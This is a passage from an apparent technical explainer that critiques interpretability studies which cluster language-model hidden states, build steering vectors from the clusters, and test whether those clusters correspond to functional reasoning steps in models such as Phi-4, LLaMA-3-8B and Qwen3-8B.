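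The trained directions clearly matter, and so does choosing the right category, but none of these controls tests whether the categories are natural units of reasoning. Suppose the researchers had divided the tokens arbitrarily, for example into numbers, short words and long words, and trained a vector for each group. The vector for numbers would make numbers more likely, so using it at the wrong tokens would lower accuracy. Picking categories at random would therefore do badly even with an arbitrary division. A stronger control would train new vectors for an arbitrary division and compare the resulting hybrid's accuracy with that of the original hybrid.

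The experiments also measure accuracy, not how often the model shows the behaviour each category describes. In one published example, the hybrid first estimated an answer of 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values and reached the correct answer, 17. That looks like checking, but linking it to a particular vector would require counting checks across many problems.

### Steering with clusters of single tokens

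*Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing K-means clusters, though its 50 clusters grouped single tokens from Phi-4 instead of pooled sequences. In the main task, the model had to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One cluster appeared when the model chose the nearest city as the next stop, another before a new path, and another before the sum of a path's distances. Of the 46 clusters that appeared regularly, eight mainly reflected notation or other features of the text.

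The researchers built the steering vectors from the output of attention heads, the parts that make up attention in each layer. They chose the 35 heads, out of 1,600, that mattered most in six simple tasks such as finding antonyms, and averaged the output of these heads over each cluster's tokens. K-means determined only which tokens went into each average, and the resulting steering vectors are again not centroids.

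They added the vectors while Phi-4 worked on the round trips and measured six behaviours. The table shows the percentage change from the unsteered model. For position, a negative number means the behaviour came earlier.

| Vector | Share of nearest-city paths | Number of paths | Position of first distance sum | Position of final answer | Verification words | Comparison words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
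| Nearest city | +56 | +72 | −74 | −5 | +104 | +126 |
| New path | +5 | +144 | −76 | +18 | +25 | +12 |
| Distance | +22 | +37 | −87 | −47 | +199 | +79 |
| Final answer | +23 | +35 | −30 | −82 | +83 | −38 |
| Comparison 1 | +38 | +44 | −63 | −7 | +655 | +1,104 |
| Comparison 2 | +30 | +48 | −65 | −14 | +707 | +527 |

The vectors evidently differ in their effects, since in every column the largest effect comes from a vector whose cluster fits the behaviour. If the top vector in each column were random and the columns were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 12,000, counting either comparison vector as a match for the last two columns.

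The six vectors are not very specific either, since all of them increased the number of paths, the share of nearest-city paths and the number of verification words. One reason may be that the researchers didn't subtract an overall average, so the vectors could share a large component. Another may be that each figure is the best result over six layers and several strengths, chosen separately for each cell, which inflates weak effects. The paper doesn't report results for random vectors of equal length, which would show how large the best of so many results can be by chance.

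The effects separated more clearly when each vector was instead fixed at the setting that worked best for its own behaviour. But at these settings, the distance, final-answer and comparison vectors reduced the number of paths by 95% to 100%. A response full of comparisons has little room for new paths, though such a large drop could also mean that the steering disrupted the response.

Lippl and colleagues tested whether the vectors only make certain words more likely. Adding a vector just before the output can do little except favour particular tokens. When they subtracted the effect of this late addition, the increase in nearest-city paths fell from 56% to 33%, and the increase in the number of paths fell from 144% to 74%. They also built new vectors from only the 100 tokens that each original vector favoured most. Most of the new vectors had weaker effects than the originals, but the one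 for comparisons increased comparison words by 2,459%, more than twice the original effect. A preference for certain words could therefore explain the result for at least that behaviour.

Steering can also show that a cluster's name is incomplete. The tokens in the first comparison cluster are mostly the total distances of finished paths, so a reader would probably name it "total distance". The researchers noticed that checks often followed these tokens and correctly predicted that the vector would induce checks.

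### Transfer between tasks and the choice of K

Vectors from competition mathematics, such as those for spatial reasoning and planning the final answer, also made Phi-4 write more paths and choose the nearest city more often. This is weak evidence that a specific function carries over between tasks, because every vector in the table above had the same two effects. A better test used two vectors with different predicted effects, taken from simple tasks that asked for the first or last stop on a path. Adding either vector right after a path in the round-trip problem made the model more likely to mention the corresponding stop, as predicted. However, this result doesn't test the clusters, because the vectors came from tasks with known answers.

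The appendix supports K = 50 with the elbow rule, which pointed to about 50 clusters, and with a comparison to K = 100. For each K, the researchers counted how often each cluster appeared in a response and measured how much the counts differed between responses. The two sets of differences had a correlation above 0.98. This suggests that conclusions about which responses are similar don't depend much on K, but it doesn't show that there are 50 groups. Repeating the steering with K = 100 would be more informative. If a cluster from K = 50 split in two and both halves gave vectors with the same effects, the boundary between them would have no apparent role in the behaviour.

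### What a successful test proves

If a vector has a larger effect than its controls, the researcher can conclude that its direction can induce the behaviour in that model, at that layer and strength. This doesn't show that the cluster's boundary is real. Suppose sentences vary continuously from confident to doubtful along one direction, with a single peak in the middle. K-means with K = 2 cuts them in half, and the vector from one centroid to the other points along that direction. Adding it could make the model steadily more doubtful, even though the data contain only one group. A cut anywhere else on the line would give the same direction, so vectors scaled to equal length would produce the same steering results.

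Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that steering a model toward or away from selected states changed its solution strategies. This suggests that their compressed vectors capture something that affects the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the boundaries between their 64 clusters matter.

A successful intervention also does not show that the model normally uses the direction. A strong vector can push hidden states into regions that they never reach in ordinary text, and the behaviour may come from the model's response to these unusual states. Raj reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of a hidden state, so that strengths can be compared across layers and models. This ratio also roughly indicates how large a disturbance the vector causes. The evidence for normal use would be stronger if subtracting a modest amount of the vector reduced the behaviour where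 it usually occurs and left other abilities intact.

Researchers can also replace a hidden state, and in small networks they can predict exactly what should follow. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, trained recurrent networks on sequences containing the pattern ABCD, surrounded by the letter E. When they replaced a network's hidden state with the one that normally accompanies A, B or C, and supplied B, C or D respectively as the next input, the network predicted C, D or E, as the pattern requires. The network reaches these replacement states by itself, so this is good evidence that it uses them to keep track of its place.

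Their tests on a large language model, LLaMA-3-8B, provide less support for clustering. They averaged hidden states at known words, such as "cheese", and kept only the coordinates that stayed close to the average. Setting these coordinates to their average values steered the text toward the word's topic, and setting them to zero could make the model avoid the word. They also learned 2,000 recurring patterns without labels using a method similar to spherical K-means, but the interventions in the main text use the labelled averages.

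### What a failed test leaves open

A vector can fail to change behaviour even when the cluster is a functional group. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, strength or tokens. The centroid may average over several regions that serve the same function, or mostly reflect sentence length. The model may store the relevant information in the variation within the cluster, as Shafran and colleagues found for the position of a multiple-choice answer. Other parts of the model may hold the same information and compensate for the change.

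A wide gap between clusters does not guarantee that steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. Failed steering is therefore not evidence that the clusters overlap.

A null result is more informative if the same procedure works with another vector. For instance, a vector from labelled examples of checking might reliably induce checks, while the vector from a cluster named "checking" does nothing at any layer or strength chosen in advance. This would show that the method can induce the behaviour, so the most likely explanation would be that the cluster's centroid doesn't capture it.

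### Clustering by influence on the output

Another approach is to build influence into the vectors before clustering them. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, did this with attributions, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the output. They had Qwen3-8B write 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions. The features came from a transcoder, a network that imitates part of each layer while keeping most of its own values at zero. If a feature has activity h and the model gives an answer token the score ℓ, the attribution is

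a = h × ∂ℓ/∂h

A feature with activity 2 that raises the score by 0.5 per unit has an attribution of 1. Averaging the attributions over an answer's tokens gives one vector per answer, which is mean-pooling applied to influence instead of hidden states. Cho and colleagues grouped answers that were similar in both attributions and meaning. Their method also penalises extra clusters, so the researcher doesn't set K directly.

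To test a cluster, they took its most central answer, scaled that answer's 5 or 10 strongest features up or down, and measured how the scores of ten answers from the cluster changed. The table shows the rank correlation between how strongly the features were scaled and the answers' scores, over nine settings.

| Source of the features | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Central answer of a cluster based on attributions and meaning | 0.20 to 0.35 |
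| Random answer from the same cluster | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Central answer of a K-means cluster based on meaning alone | −0.13 to 0.05 |

Some of this success follows from how the intervention is defined. It changes each feature's activity by ε × h × sign(a), where ε is the strength. Multiplying by the slope ∂ℓ/∂h gives an expected change in the score of ε × |a|, which is positive whenever ε is. Scaling the features up should therefore favour the answer they came from, whatever cluster it is in. The effect on other answers in the cluster is more informative. It is moderate for the joint clusters and almost absent for those based on meaning, so answers with similar meanings evidently need not depend on the same features. The steering comparison doesn't include K-means on attributions alone, so it can't show whether adding meaning helped.

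Cho and colleagues caution that when an intervention succeeds, other features might have worked too. Wording also still affects attributions, because the words of an answer are part of the output. When the model was asked who sang a particular song, the three broadest clusters each contained many different artists and differed mainly in style, such as whether the song title was in bold.
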